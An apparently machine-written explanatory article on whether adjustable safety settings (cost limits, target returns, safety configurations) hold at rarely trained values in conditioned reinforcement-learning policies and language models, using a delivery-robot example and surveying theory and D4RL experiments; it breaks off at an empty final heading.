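# Adjustable safety settings on AI systems: do they hold at values rarely seen in training?

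## What a safety setting is and how a model learns to follow one

An adjustable safety setting is a value that a user or deployer gives an AI system at run time to specify how cautious it should be. The value can be a number, such as the most near-collisions a delivery robot may have on one round. It can also be text, such as a games company's rules on which violent scenes a writing assistant may produce. The developer trains one model, and the user or deployer chooses the level of caution later and can change it without further training.

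Stricter safety limits usually make an AI system slower or less useful, so one fixed level suits few situations, which is why adjustable settings exist. *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that should work under one limit on an empty highway and another in a crowded city. *Controllable Safety Alignment* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar case for language models. Game developers need language that a general-purpose assistant would refuse to write, and retraining a model for every customer like this costs too much.

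Learning to follow a safety setting is difficult because the training data covers some values of the setting far more than others. Recorded data can contain plenty of ordinary behaviour but very little exceptionally careful behaviour, which may be what a worried user asks for. Most of the terms used to study this problem come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns how to act from the results of its actions.

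### Reward, cost and the constrained decision problem

*Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) describes the basic loop. At each step, an agent observes the state of its surroundings and takes an action, and the environment returns a new state and a number called the reward. An episode is one run from start to finish, and the return is its total reward. The policy is the rule that turns a state into an action. In current systems, a neural network usually computes the policy, often as a set of probabilities over the possible actions.

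An imaginary delivery robot earns a reward of 1 for each parcel it hands over. An episode is one delivery round, and a round with 40 deliveries has a return of 40. The robot should also keep its distance from pedestrians. Its designer could subtract a penalty from the reward for every close pass, but Bista warns against relying on penalties. Even with a penalty of 100 for a collision, a policy may still lead to collisions if the reward elsewhere outweighs the penalty, or if the designer put the penalty on the wrong scale. Researchers therefore keep a second tally, called the cost. The robot's cost rises by 1 each time it passes within half a metre of a person.

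With the two tallies apart, the task becomes what the field calls a constrained Markov decision process:

maximise E[R] over all policies, subject to E[C] ≤ κ

R is the return of an episode, C is its total cost, and κ (kappa) is the cost limit. E is the average over many episodes run with the same policy, so a policy can satisfy the condition and still exceed the limit in some episodes. A policy that satisfies the condition is feasible, and *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes the agent's task as finding the feasible policy with the most reward. The constraint violation is the amount by which the actual cost exceeds the limit. With a limit of 50, the violation is 12 for a cost of 62 and zero for a cost of 20. More reward is always better, but under the same limit a cost of 20 is no better than a cost of 45.

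Many methods for this problem fix the limit κ before training starts. *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) objects that each new limit then requires retraining. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues, 2025) states the wider task of finding one policy that earns as much reward as possible under each limit in a range. Such a policy needs the limit as an input alongside the state. A conditioned policy is a single trained model that takes a setting as an input and should change its behaviour with that setting.

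### Training on recorded runs, then asking for an outcome

Many conditioned policies learn from recorded episodes without any new trials, an approach known as offline reinforcement learning. The network learns which actions led to any given total reward, high or low, rather than searching for the actions that bring the most. *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (2022) explains that this makes every recorded episode usable, since a poor episode is a correct example of how to get a poor result.

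*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) traces the idea to work from 2019. It became popular in 2021, when Chen, Lu and colleagues used the kind of network that underlies language models for it in *Decision Transformer*. Liu and colleagues added a tally of cost in 2023. With both tallies, the procedure has four steps.

1. Label the records. At each step of each recorded run, a program adds up the reward still to come, called the return-to-go, and the cost still to come, called the cost-to-go. A round with 40 parcels and a cost of 50 starts with the labels 40 and 50. After its first 10 parcels and 15 close passes, the labels read 30 and 35.
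2. Train the network to predict the recorded action from the recent states, actions and labels. Nobody marks any run as good or bad.
3. Ask for an outcome. At run time the user supplies the two starting labels: a target return, which is the return the policy should achieve, and a target cost.
4. Act, subtract and repeat. After each action the program subtracts the reward just earned from the return-to-go and the cost just incurred from the cost-to-go. The network receives the reduced numbers at the next step.

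The loop works with more than one type of network. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2022 version that follows the same steps with a small, plain network. *CORMA* (2026), a method for tasks with several constraints, still presents the two subtractions as the traditional procedure.

With unlimited data and a network able to fit it, training of this kind has a definite end point. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write it with Bayes' rule:

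π(a | s, F) = β(a | s) × P(F | s, a) / P(F | s)

F is the requested pair of return and cost, and β(a | s) is how often the recorded behaviour included action a in state s. P(F | s, a) is how often a run ended with the requested pair after that action, and P(F | s) is how often it did so whichever action was taken in s. The conditioned policy is thus the recorded behaviour, reweighted towards actions that tended to come before the requested outcome. If no run reached F, both probabilities are zero and the formula is undefined. The network will still produce an action, but the data don't determine which one.

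Bai and colleagues also point out that this training doesn't match the constrained problem, which only requires cost to stay at or below a limit. The model instead learns to reproduce the target cost. A well-trained robot with a target cost of 60 will therefore make about 60 close passes, even where 20 would have allowed just as many deliveries.

The subtraction can also push the target outside the range of the training data during a run. Suppose the robot starts with a target cost of 5, which is within that range, and makes six close passes. Its cost-to-go is now −1, which no recorded run can contain because costs are never negative. An engineer can prevent this by stopping the count at zero.

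### The kinds of setting

Target returns and cost limits are two of the six kinds of setting in use:

- Target return: the total reward the user asks for in one episode, say 40 parcels.
- Cost limit: the largest total of harmful or forbidden events allowed in one episode, say 5 close passes.
- Preference weights: numbers that sum to one and state how much each objective counts, say 0.7 for speed and 0.3 for distance from people.
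- Risk level: the share of worst outcomes on which a risk-averse policy concentrates, say the worst tenth of rounds.
- Safety configuration: a written description, given to a language model at run time, of what content is allowed.
- Threshold on a separate filter: the score at which a second program blocks an action or a text, as in some commercial products.

Risk levels appear in both robotics and language modelling. *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (2026) describes navigation methods that change the risk level during operation without retraining. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) trains one language model to work at whichever level the user selects. It does not settle how to choose the right level for a given use. A filter threshold differs from the other five settings because the model never receives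 it. In robotics, Bista calls such a filter a shield, which rejects or alters an unsafe action before the robot carries it out.

Training on recorded runs is only one way to make a model follow a setting. De las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026) explain in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* that, with preference weights, the training program typically draws new weights at random for each episode and uses them to combine the objectives into one score. Yao and colleagues gather experience at a few cost limits and train the policy to work at others. For language models, Zhang and colleagues build examples that match a safety configuration and a user's request with a preferred answer and a rejected one. In all these methods the designer controls how much practice the model gets at each value of the setting, whereas with recorded runs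 that depends on how the robot behaved in the past.

### Common, rare, outside the range, or impossible

A setting's coverage is the amount of training data at or near it. A common setting has many training episodes close by. A rare setting inside the trained range has few episodes nearby but still lies between the lowest and highest values in the data. Using a setting between trained values is called interpolation, and using one outside that range is called extrapolation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out that the training objective does not constrain what a policy does when the user asks for a return far above anything in the data.

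No policy can meet some settings, and more data would not help. A robot on a packed market street may be unable to finish its round with fewer than 10 close passes, however well it steers. Liu and colleagues treat a pair of target return and target cost as infeasible if the return exceeds the best one recorded at that cost, which an engineer can compute from the records. A policy better than any in the records might still achieve a pair that this test labels infeasible.

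These distinctions fit cost limits well but other settings less neatly. Preference weights that sum to one are never impossible to follow, because for any such weights some policy scores best or comes as close to best as one likes. Written configurations have no lowest or highest value, so the nearest thing to extrapolation is a configuration with a kind of rule that no training configuration contained. A written configuration is impossible to satisfy when two of its rules conflict.

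### The delivery robot, asked for a cost of 5

The robot now has a history of 1,000 recorded rounds. In 900 of them, the cost was between 30 and 70 and the robot delivered about 40 parcels. Another 98 had costs from 10 to 30 or from 70 to 90. Only two had costs below 10. The robot delivered 14 parcels at a cost of 4 in one, and 19 parcels at a cost of 8 in the other. A user who must send the robot past a school asks for a cost limit of 5.

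The setting of 5 is rare but falls just inside the trained range of 4 to 90. If the two careful rounds had instead had costs of 6 and 8, 5 would have been below the range, and the same request would have been extrapolation.

A cost-to-go of 5 is common in the training data. A round that cost 50 reached it late in the route, and every other round reached it at some point, except the one that cost 4. But the data contain almost no examples of a cost-to-go of 5 at the start of the route, which is the robot's situation under the user's request.

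Bayes' rule shows how much the result then depends on the two careful rounds. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 rounds used a back lane, including both careful ones, and the rest kept to the main street. If both careful rounds count as close enough to 5, the probability of choosing the lane rises from 0.1 to 0.1 × 0.02 / 0.002 = 1. One extra careful round by the main street would have made it two-thirds.

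The user must also supply a target return, and that choice can change which case applies. Wachi and colleagues describe the typical practice as requesting the highest return in the data and setting the target cost to the limit. If the robot delivered 48 parcels in its best round, the request would be for 48 parcels at a cost of 5, although neither careful round delivered more than 19. Both numbers lie inside the recorded ranges, but the pair is infeasible by Liu and colleagues' test, and perhaps no policy could achieve it. A target of 15 parcels would keep the request close to the two careful rounds.

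The records also don't prove that a limit of 5 is achievable past the school. Liu and colleagues caution that datasets can include lucky runs with high reward and low cost. Both careful rounds may have taken place on a Sunday morning, with low cost because the pavements were empty rather than because of the steering. On a weekday at closing time, there might be no policy that could meet a limit of 5.

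### Five ways to fail

A response curve plots the system's behavior against the requested setting. For a cost limit, a policy that follows the setting stays on or below the diagonal line where actual cost equals the requested limit. The table gives invented averages for the robot at four settings, first for a policy that follows the setting and then for each kind of failure.

| Behaviour | Cost when asked for 60 | Asked for 40 | Asked for 20 | Asked for 5 | Parcels when asked for 5 |
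|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the setting | 58 | 39 | 19 | 5 | 15 |
| Setting ignored | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| Stops changing past a point | 58 | 39 | 31 | 31 | 33 |
| Performance collapses | 58 | 39 | 19 | 2 | 0 |
| Moves the wrong way | 58 | 39 | 45 | 52 | 40 |
| Right way, wrong amount | 58 | 46 | 34 | 22 | 26 |

A policy ignores the setting if it behaves the same whatever the user requests. Here the robot drives its ordinary round every time. Behaviour stops changing past a point when stricter requests lower the robot's cost to about 30 but no further. Performance collapses when the system no longer does its job. This robot stays at the depot, but a collapsed policy could equally steer erratically and have a high cost. Behaviour moves the wrong way when a stricter request leads to more close passes. In the last row, each stricter request makes the robot more careful, but not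 by enough. At a request of 5, the constraint violation is 17.

Some of these failures are easy to miss. The robot that ignores its setting respects a limit of 60 because its usual cost is 50, so it would pass a test that used only loose limits. The robot that stays at the depot respects every limit, so only its parcel count reveals the failure. A single trial at a limit of 5 is not enough either, because a cost of about 50 could come from a policy that ignores the setting or from one whose cost rises as the limit falls. Telling them apart takes results at several limits.

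Summary scores can hide the same problems. De las Heras Molins and colleagues point out that an agent can do well on the standard measures for preference weights while being insensitive to the weights. Expected utility, for example, scores each set of weights using the best result the agent produced under any weights, even if the weights being scored didn't lead to that result. As a complement, they propose rank correlation, which measures how consistently a higher setting goes with a higher result. It is zero when the two are unrelated and negative when results fall as the setting rises across the whole range. But for the robot that moves the wrong way only below 40, Spearman's rank correlation is still positive, at 0.2. The robot in the last row gets a perfect 1 because rank correlation depends only on the order of the results, not on their size.

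The robot can also err by being too cautious. If the user sets a cost limit of 5 and the robot delivers six parcels at a cost of 1, the constraint violation is zero. Wachi and colleagues call this excessively conservative behaviour and distinguish it from violation, because it reduces deliveries without making pedestrians worse off.

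## What theory predicts for settings with little training data

Most of the theory concerns models that learn from recorded runs. Researchers have worked out which policy this training leads to at each setting and how far its results can differ from what was requested. The guarantees weaken as a setting becomes rarer or as chance plays a larger part in the outcome, and they don't cover settings that no recorded run reached.

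### What the model learns at each setting

At each recorded step, the training program penalises the network by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the recorded action. Suppose ten recorded steps share the same history and final outcome, and the robot turned left in seven and right in three. The average penalty is lowest when the network gives left a probability of 0.7. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the policy therefore gives each action a probability equal to its share of the recorded steps with that history and outcome.

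Applying Bayes' rule to this share gives the reweighting formula that Bai and colleagues use. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) derive the same formula for returns alone in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* Wachi and colleagues extend the formula to continuous outcomes by replacing probabilities with densities.

The training penalty also explains why the formula is undefined for an outcome that no run reached. No recorded step combines the history with that outcome, so the penalty is zero whatever the network outputs there. The network's behaviour in that case depends on its design and on what it learned at other settings.

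Even unlimited data does not always fill such a gap. In an example by Brandfonbrener and colleagues, one set of runs starts at location A and always ends with a return of 0. A second set starts at location B, passes through a location that the first set also visits, and always ends with a return of 1. Together, the two sets contain every step of a route from A to a return of 1. But no single run followed that route, so a request for a return of 1 from A is undefined, however many runs the two sets contain.

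### Coverage and predictability

Brandfonbrener and colleagues also give conditions under which a request comes true. They assume unlimited data, a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and the usual subtraction of each reward from the target. Their bound is

target return − average actual return ≤ ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

H is the number of steps in an episode. The coverage α is the share of recorded runs that achieved exactly the target return, taken at the starting state where this share is lowest. The surprise rate ε is the largest probability, at any step, that the reward or the next state differs from a fixed prediction.

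If the environment holds no surprises, ε is zero and the policy reaches the target for any α above zero. With unlimited data, rarity does harm only when the environment is partly random, but the harm can then be large. In a 100-step episode with a maximum return of 100, a bound above 100 is uninformative. For a common setting with α = 0.2, the bound is informative if fewer than about one step in 700 brings a surprise. For a rare setting with α = 0.002, like the delivery robot's two careful rounds in 1,000, surprises must occur in fewer than one step in 50,000, and pedestrians cause them much more often than that.

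The policy may still work when the bound is uninformative. But Brandfonbrener and colleagues also construct problems in which the error is about as large as ε/α, so a better proof could not remove that ratio in general.

Training on a finite number of runs adds a further error, because the network only approximates the ideal policy. The bound on this error is inversely proportional to the coverage α and to the fourth root of the number of runs. By this bound, a setting with a hundredth of the coverage would need a hundred million times as much data for the same guarantee. Brandfonbrener and colleagues don't know whether the fourth root is the true rate, so the real requirement may be much lower.

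Careful episodes can also be rare because every step in them must be careful. If the recorded robot handles each crossing carefully half the time and a round has 20 crossings, it handles all 20 carefully in about one round in a million. Brandfonbrener and colleagues build a fully predictable environment with this property, in which learning a good policy takes on the order of 10^(H/2) runs, where H is the number of steps in an episode. For 20 steps, that is ten billion runs. Dynamic programming, the older family of methods that estimates the value of single steps and chains the estimates together, avoids the problem because it needs examples of careful crossings, which are plentiful, rather than of entirely careful rounds.

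The network may still do better at a rare setting than expected from these numbers. If it can represent only a limited, well-structured family of policies, it also learns something about unusual outcomes from runs with ordinary ones. The theory allows for this kind of generalization, but an engineer can't use it to predict whether a particular network will generalize correctly.

### How far the result can be from the request

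The 2022 bound covers a single return and only limits how far the result can fall short. Someone who sets a cost limit also needs to know how far the cost can overshoot. In 2025, Wachi and colleagues extended the analysis to return and cost together, with errors in both directions. They express the gap for a requested pair z as

actual − requested = bias(z) + (H² / √n) × W(z) + remainder

n is the number of recorded episodes. W(z) is a random function with an average of zero, which reflects the accident of which episodes happened to be in the data. The remainder shrinks faster than 1/√n. The bias is at most

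[2C × (H²ε + δ) + H² × c] / η + H² × √(m/2)

The coverage η is the density of recorded outcomes at z, seen from the start of the episode, and the theorem requires it to be above zero. The surprise rate ε has nearly the same meaning as before, and δ is the size of small random variations in reward and cost that don't count as surprises. C is the highest density at z after any history (or 1, if that is larger), and c is how much the density can change close to z. Finally, m is the average mismatch between the ideal policy and the best one the network can represent.

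Rare settings are affected most by the bias, the first part of the bound. Halving the coverage doubles the bias, and collecting more episodes of the same kind does not reduce it because it does not depend on n. More episodes do shrink the random term, but halving it takes four times as many. For 1,000 episodes of 100 steps, H²/√n is about 316. The loss in a 100-step episode cannot exceed 100 on this scale, so the guarantee is useful only if W(z) is far below 1. The result also describes what happens as n grows very large, which is very different from having two episodes near a setting.

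W usually varies smoothly with the setting, so neighbouring settings have similar random errors. Wachi and colleagues later use this to calibrate the requests. Their measured curves on simulated robots do show costs both above and below the target.

The term with m can greatly understate the error at rare settings, because m is an average over all recorded runs and rare outcomes barely affect it. Suppose that in a one-step task with results between 0 and 1, the best available network is perfect except in the 2 runs out of 1,000 with the rare outcome, where it gives the right action a probability of only 0.37. On the logarithmic scale that Wachi and colleagues use, the mismatch is 1 in those two runs and 0.002 on average. The term is then about 0.03, although the result at the rare setting could be off by 0.63. Brandfonbrener and colleagues divide their corresponding term by the coverage,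 so it is the safer guide here.

The two theorems also suit different kinds of cost. The 2022 theorem requires some recorded runs to have hit the target exactly, which can happen when the cost is a count of close passes. The 2025 theorem requires a smooth spread of outcomes, as when the cost is the number of seconds spent too close to people.

### Asking for better than anything on record

*Free from Bellman Completeness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) gives a two-step example of what happens just beyond the data. At each step, the agent chooses between a bad action, which earns 0, and a good action, which earns 1. Nothing is random, and the best possible return is 2. The data contain two runs, one with the bad action followed by the good one, and the other with the order reversed. Both runs earned 1.

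| Recorded run | Return-to-go at step 1 | Action | Return-to-go at step 2 | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | bad | 1 | good |
| Second | 1 | good | 0 | bad |

The records include both actions at both steps, so they cover the whole environment. But at step 1, a return-to-go of 1 appears once with each action, so the network learns to choose each action half the time. A user now asks for 2, which never appears at step 1. Zhou and colleagues assume that, for an unfamiliar request, the network blends what it learned for familiar requests in the same state. The only familiar request at step 1 is 1, so under this assumption the policy chooses the bad action half the time.

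If the network chooses the good action first, the return-to-go falls to 1, a value familiar from training at step 2, and the network chooses the good action again. If it chooses the bad action first, the return-to-go is still 2, which is another unfamiliar value. Even if the network then always chooses the good action, its average return is only 1.5.

The same thing can happen with costs. If one recorded round shows careful driving only on the first street and another only on the second, training on those rounds doesn't teach the robot to be careful on both when a user asks for a cost of zero.

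This example relies on Zhou and colleagues' assumption about blending, which is that the network doesn't transfer lessons between states. At step 2, the higher return-to-go goes with the good action, and a network that applied this pattern to step 1 would get the request right.

They have another result that needs no such assumption. It uses two environments, each with two steps and a choice between left and right at each step. In environment P, right earns a point at step 1 and left earns one at step 2. In environment Q, left earns a point at both steps. The records from P contain the runs left-left and right-right, while those from Q contain left-right and right-left. Each of the four runs earns one point. Once each step is labelled with its return-to-go, the two datasets contain the same combinations of step, return-to-go and action. A network that receives only the current state and the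 return-to-go must therefore learn the same policy from both. Yet a return of 2 requires starting with right in P and with left in Q. Whatever the network does at step 1, it loses at least half a point on average in one of the two environments.

Zhou and colleagues propose filling the gap with simulated runs. They train one model to predict how the environment responds and another to imitate the recorded agent, then use both to generate many new runs. They keep the runs whose predicted return exceeds the highest in the recorded data and train the conditioned policy on them. In the two-step example, some simulated runs would include the good action twice, so the training data would cover a request for 2. The method requires an accurate model of the environment, and Zhou and colleagues leave environments with random outcomes as an open problem.

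### Careful runs and lucky runs

Random outcomes also cause problems at settings with plenty of data. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, attribute this to confusing good choices with good luck. A record of a low-cost run shows which actions preceded that result, but not how often the same actions ended badly.

Suppose the robot reaches a junction with two routes. Route A always costs 1. Route B costs 0 with probability 0.8 and 20 with probability 0.2, because school groups sometimes fill the pavement, so its average cost is 0.2 × 20 = 4. In the recorded data, the robot took each route half the time. A user now asks for a cost of 0.

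A fraction 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the recorded runs had a cost of 0, and all of them used B. At a setting of 0, the reweighting formula gives A a probability of 0.5 × 0 / 0.4 = 0 and B a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.4 = 1. The robot always takes B, which has an expected cost of 4. At a setting of 1, it always takes A, which has a cost of 1, because B never costs exactly 1. Tightening the setting from 1 to 0 therefore raises the expected cost from 1 to 4.

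More data would not fix this error, because the calculation already uses the true probabilities, and more runs would only estimate them more precisely. Coverage is not the problem either, since 40% of runs achieved the requested cost. The error is consistent with Brandfonbrener and colleagues' bound, which allows a gap of up to 18 on this cost scale when the surprise rate is 0.2 and the coverage is 0.4.

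Lucky outcomes raise the expected cost more when careful behaviour is rare in the records. Suppose there is a third action, C, in which the robot waits until the pavement is clear and always incurs a cost of 0. The recorded robot chose C at 1% of junctions and split the rest evenly between A and B. Zero-cost runs from C then make up 1% of the records, and zero-cost runs from B make up 39.6%. When asked for a cost of 0, the robot waits only about 2.5% of the time and otherwise takes B, for an expected cost of 3.9. If the records had contained all three actions equally often, the robot would wait 56% of the time and the expected cost would fall to 1.8.

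Changing the target can sometimes help, as a request for 1 does at the original junction. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give a case where it can't. A good action succeeds 99% of the time and a bad one 1% of the time, but the recorded agent chose the good action in only 1% of runs. The only possible returns are 0 and 1. When asked for 1, the policy still chooses the bad action half the time, because both actions produced the same number of successes in the recorded runs.

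### What conditioning on success does improve

*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (January 2026) proves that a policy trained perfectly on successful runs never has a lower probability of success than the recorded behaviour. At the junction with only A and B, this holds if success means a cost of exactly 0. The probability of success rises from 0.4 to 0.8, but the expected cost also rises, from 2.5 to 4. The policy has improved on the literal request, but that request was the wrong one, because the user presumably wanted few close passes on average.

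The same paper shows how strictness causes this, using an example with 100 options that give random rewards between 0 and 1. Ninety-nine average 0.5 but often give very high or very low rewards, and one reliably gives about 0.9. Training on runs with rewards above a moderately high threshold helps, because the reliable option passes it more often than the others do. At a still higher threshold, most of the runs that pass come from the volatile options, and the resulting policy does worse than the recorded behaviour.

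The training program can match the definition of success to the user's aim by labeling each run a success with a probability that falls steadily as the run's cost rises. At the junction, a run with a cost of 0 would always count as a success, one with a cost of 1 would count 95% of the time, and one with a cost of 20 would never count. A then succeeds 95% of the time and B 80%, so the policy chooses A with a probability of 0.54. The expected cost falls only slightly, from 2.5 to about 2.4, and the user no longer has a setting to adjust.

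This approach typically takes small steps. The paper proves that three quantities are equal in each state: the relative improvement, a measure of how much the policy has changed, and the variation in success rates between the recorded actions. If the recorded actions all have similar chances of success, the trained policy will hardly differ from the recorded one. An engineer can measure how much the policy has changed without new trials, and so detect one kind of ignored setting before deployment.

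Language models have an advantage here because each new word is added to the words before it, so the existing text and the new word fully determine the next state. The 2026 paper shows that a low training error on successful texts then carries over to use without the usual penalty for reaching different states. Chance could still play a role if the outcome depended on something outside the text, such as a reader's mood.

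### Taking luck out of the labels

Paster and colleagues prove a condition for when a policy of this kind can reliably achieve a target that appears in the data. Knowing that a run achieved the target must not change the odds of what the environment did after any action. A cost of 0 fails this condition at the junction, because B turned out well in every run that took it and achieved that cost, but in only 80% of all runs that took it.

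Their method, ESPER, changes the labels to meet the condition. One network sorts the recorded runs into groups, and a second is trained to predict from the groups how the environment will respond. The first network learns to make the groups useless for that prediction but still informative about the agent's actions. ESPER then replaces each run's return with the average return of its group and trains the conditioned policy on these averages.

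At the junction, the ideal groups are the runs with A and the runs with B, with average costs of 1 and 4. A request for 1 selects A. A request for 0, which was misleading before, now matches no group. This is more accurate, because neither action can deliver an average cost of 0, but it leaves the behaviour at 0 undefined. Averages also need enough runs to be reliable. The label for a group of two careful rounds from the same quiet Sunday morning would still depend a lot on luck.

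In tests from 2022, on a scale where 1 is the best possible average return, ESPER scored 1.0 on a simple gambling task, 0.99 on Connect Four against a partly random opponent and 0.81 on the puzzle game 2048. Decision Transformer, which conditions on each run's own return, scored −0.02, 0.80 and 0.57. These scores measure each method's best performance, not its behaviour at rare settings. Later theory has not solved the problem of unpredictable environments, since Wachi and colleagues' 2025 theorem still assumes nearly predictable ones.

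### A bound for limits between the trained ones

Another way to avoid the luck problem is to estimate the expected cost of each action directly. Such an estimate for B would average the good and bad outcomes and come to 4. Yao and colleagues take this route in their method, CCPO, which gathers experience at a few cost limits and estimates expected costs at the limits in between. They prove that, with a chosen level of confidence, the violation at an untrained limit is at most

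q × B(p) / N^b(p) × σ × K × √M

N is the number of training limits, and q is a constant set by the confidence level. The other symbols come from two assumptions about the value function, which gives the expected future reward or cost after an action.

Yao and colleagues assume that the value function is a sum of M products, each multiplying a feature of the state and action by a coefficient that depends only on the limit. Each feature has size at most K. They also assume that each coefficient is a polynomial of degree p in the limit, plus random noise of size at most σ. B(p) and b(p) depend only on the degree, and b(p) grows with it. More training limits therefore shrink the bound, and do so faster when the polynomials have a higher degree.

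The bound follows because a policy that keeps its estimated cost within the limit can exceed the limit in true cost by at most the error in the estimate. This requires that some policy can meet the limit, that training finds such a policy, and that the assumptions describe the task.

The factorising assumption is easier to accept than the smoothness assumption, because a large enough set of features can approximate most functions, although each extra feature loosens the bound. If the robot's best policy uses the main street at every limit above 10 but must switch to the back lane below it, the value function may bend sharply or jump near 10. A polynomial fitted at limits of 20, 40 and 60 would miss this change. Its error at 10 would be systematic, but the theorem treats such errors as random noise.

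The proof also requires the training limits to be evenly spaced across the range. A designer who collects new data can space them this way, but recorded data is rarely spread evenly. For example, 900 of the delivery robot's 1,000 rounds had costs between 30 and 70.

Finally, the bound holds only inside the stated range, and errors can be much larger outside it. Three training limits can determine a polynomial of degree 2 at most. If the estimates at 20, 40 and 60 each have an independent error with a typical size of 1, a degree 2 curve through all three has a typical error of about 0.85 at a limit of 30. At a limit of 5, the one requested for the street past the school, the typical error is 3.2, even if the true relationship is smooth.

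## Experiments with target returns inside and beyond the data

Theory gives no guarantees about requests that no recorded run reached, so only experiments can show how a given network responds to them. Many of these experiments use target returns and D4RL, a public collection of recordings. The recordings come from simulated bodies that earn reward for moving forward: the one-legged hopper, the two-legged walker2d and halfcheetah, and the four-legged ant. Scores usually run from 0 for random movement to 100 for an expert policy.

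The collection has three main kinds of data for each body, and the kind determines which returns are common, rare or absent. Medium data come from a single policy that scores about a third as well as an expert. Medium-replay data contain the experience a program stored while learning to reach that level, including its early failures. Medium-expert data combine runs by the medium policy with runs by an expert.

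### The first test, in 2021

Chen and colleagues ran Decision Transformer at a wide range of target returns on Atari games and medium-replay data. Requested and achieved returns were highly correlated on every task, and on Pong, halfcheetah and walker2d the two matched almost perfectly. On some games, such as Seaquest, the request could exceed the best return in the data, and the researchers concluded that the model can sometimes extrapolate.

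The Seaquest result is less impressive than it sounds. The model learned from 1% of the available recordings, and its best score was 2.5 on a scale where a professional player scores 100. Such weak data leaves a lot of room for improvement, so exceeding it is little evidence of how the model would handle requests close to the best possible performance.

### Asking for an expert's return

A year later, *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Zheng and Grover, 2022) compared Decision Transformer with RvS, the later version that uses a small, plain network. RvS receives only the current state and the average reward it should earn per remaining step. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, RvS matches Decision Transformer on most of the D4RL movement data with a small fraction of the parameters. But RvS's developers had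 tuned the target return separately for each dataset, which requires new trials. Nguyen and colleagues instead set every network's target to an expert's return.

On walker2d, RvS and Decision Transformer both handled target returns above any in the data when trained on the medium or medium-expert datasets. With medium-replay data, where most runs have low returns, RvS's performance fell sharply once the target passed a point near the best recorded return, while Decision Transformer's stayed flat.

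That comparison shows one run of each network. Over ten runs with an expert's return as the target, the two scored almost the same on the walker2d medium-replay data, 54.0 and 53.4. They differed much more on the halfcheetah medium-replay data, where RvS scored −0.4, slightly worse than random movement, and Decision Transformer scored 34.5.

Nguyen and colleagues suspected that Decision Transformer's performance stays stable at target returns beyond the data because the model can ignore the target. It receives the target return, the state and the previous action as separate inputs, and its attention layers determine how much each input contributes. During training, the states and past actions already predict the next action well, so the network can give the target return little weight. RvS has no attention layers and always uses the target return in its calculation.

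DT-Concat, a variant built to test this, joins the state and the requested return into one input at each step, so it can't drop the request without also dropping the state. Its performance depended strongly on the requested return and degraded quickly when the request went beyond the data.

A flat curve can therefore appear either because the network has learned to respond to an extreme request with its best behaviour or because the request has stopped influencing it. Trials with high requests alone can't separate the two, because both produce a steady, respectable score. The results suggest a trade-off for networks trained only to imitate recorded actions, because the more strongly the request influences the action, the more damage an unfamiliar request can do.

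### Reweighting the data and raising the requests

Nguyen and colleagues' remedy has two parts. The first, trajectory weighting, makes training use high-return runs more often. The program sorts the runs into 20 bins by return and draws from each bin with a probability proportional to

f / (f + λ) × exp(−(r* − r) / κ)

Here f is the share of runs in the bin, r is their average return and r* is the best return in the data. They set λ to 0.01 and κ to the gap between the best return and the 90th percentile. Suppose the best bin holds 2 of 1,000 runs, and another bin holds 900 runs with returns one κ lower. The weights reduce how often training draws from the common bin from 450 times as often as from the best one to about twice as often.

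The weighting adds no new runs, however. If luck produced the two best ones, the network now sees the same luck many more times.

The second part, conservative regularisation, trains the network on raised requests. The program takes runs from the top 5% by return and adds a random amount to their requests, so that the starting request is at least as high as the best recorded return. It then penalises the network for departing from the actions in those runs. The network learns to keep its actions close to those in the best runs when a request is beyond the data.

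Results depend on which runs receive the penalty. When Nguyen and colleagues applied it to the top half of the runs, or to all of them, walker2d results on the medium-replay data were poor. Both choices tied very high requested returns to the actions of mediocre runs.

The table gives scores with an expert's return as the target, averaged over ten runs.

| Data | RvS | RvS with remedy | Decision Transformer | Decision Transformer with remedy |
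|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d medium-replay | 54.0 | 72.8 | 53.4 | 60.5 |
| Halfcheetah medium | 16.2 | 42.2 | 42.5 | 41.6 |
| Halfcheetah medium-replay | −0.4 | 40.4 | 34.5 | 36.9 |
| Average over nine datasets | 64.6 | 76.5 | 66.7 | 71.9 |

The average gain was 18% for RvS and 8% for Decision Transformer. More than 60% of the gain for RvS came from the two halfcheetah datasets, where it had failed worst. Weighting alone did not prevent the collapse and sometimes made it worse. On the halfcheetah medium data, RvS scored 16.2 with neither change, 4.0 with weighting alone, and 40.7 with raised requests alone.

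An engineer could instead cap every request at the best recorded return. But the best target for RvS on the walker2d medium data was only 0.8 times that return, so a cap would still need tuning. A cap also rules out any improvement on the data. In the Atari games Qbert and Seaquest, Nguyen and colleagues asked for five times the best recorded return, and RvS with the remedy earned far more than any recorded run. It still scored only 19.1 in Qbert and 1.4 in Seaquest, on a scale where a professional player scores 100.

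The remedy aims at steady performance, and Nguyen and colleagues count a method as reliable even if it doesn't achieve the requested return. With the remedy, the response curve mostly levels off past a point instead of collapsing.

### Requests inside the recorded range

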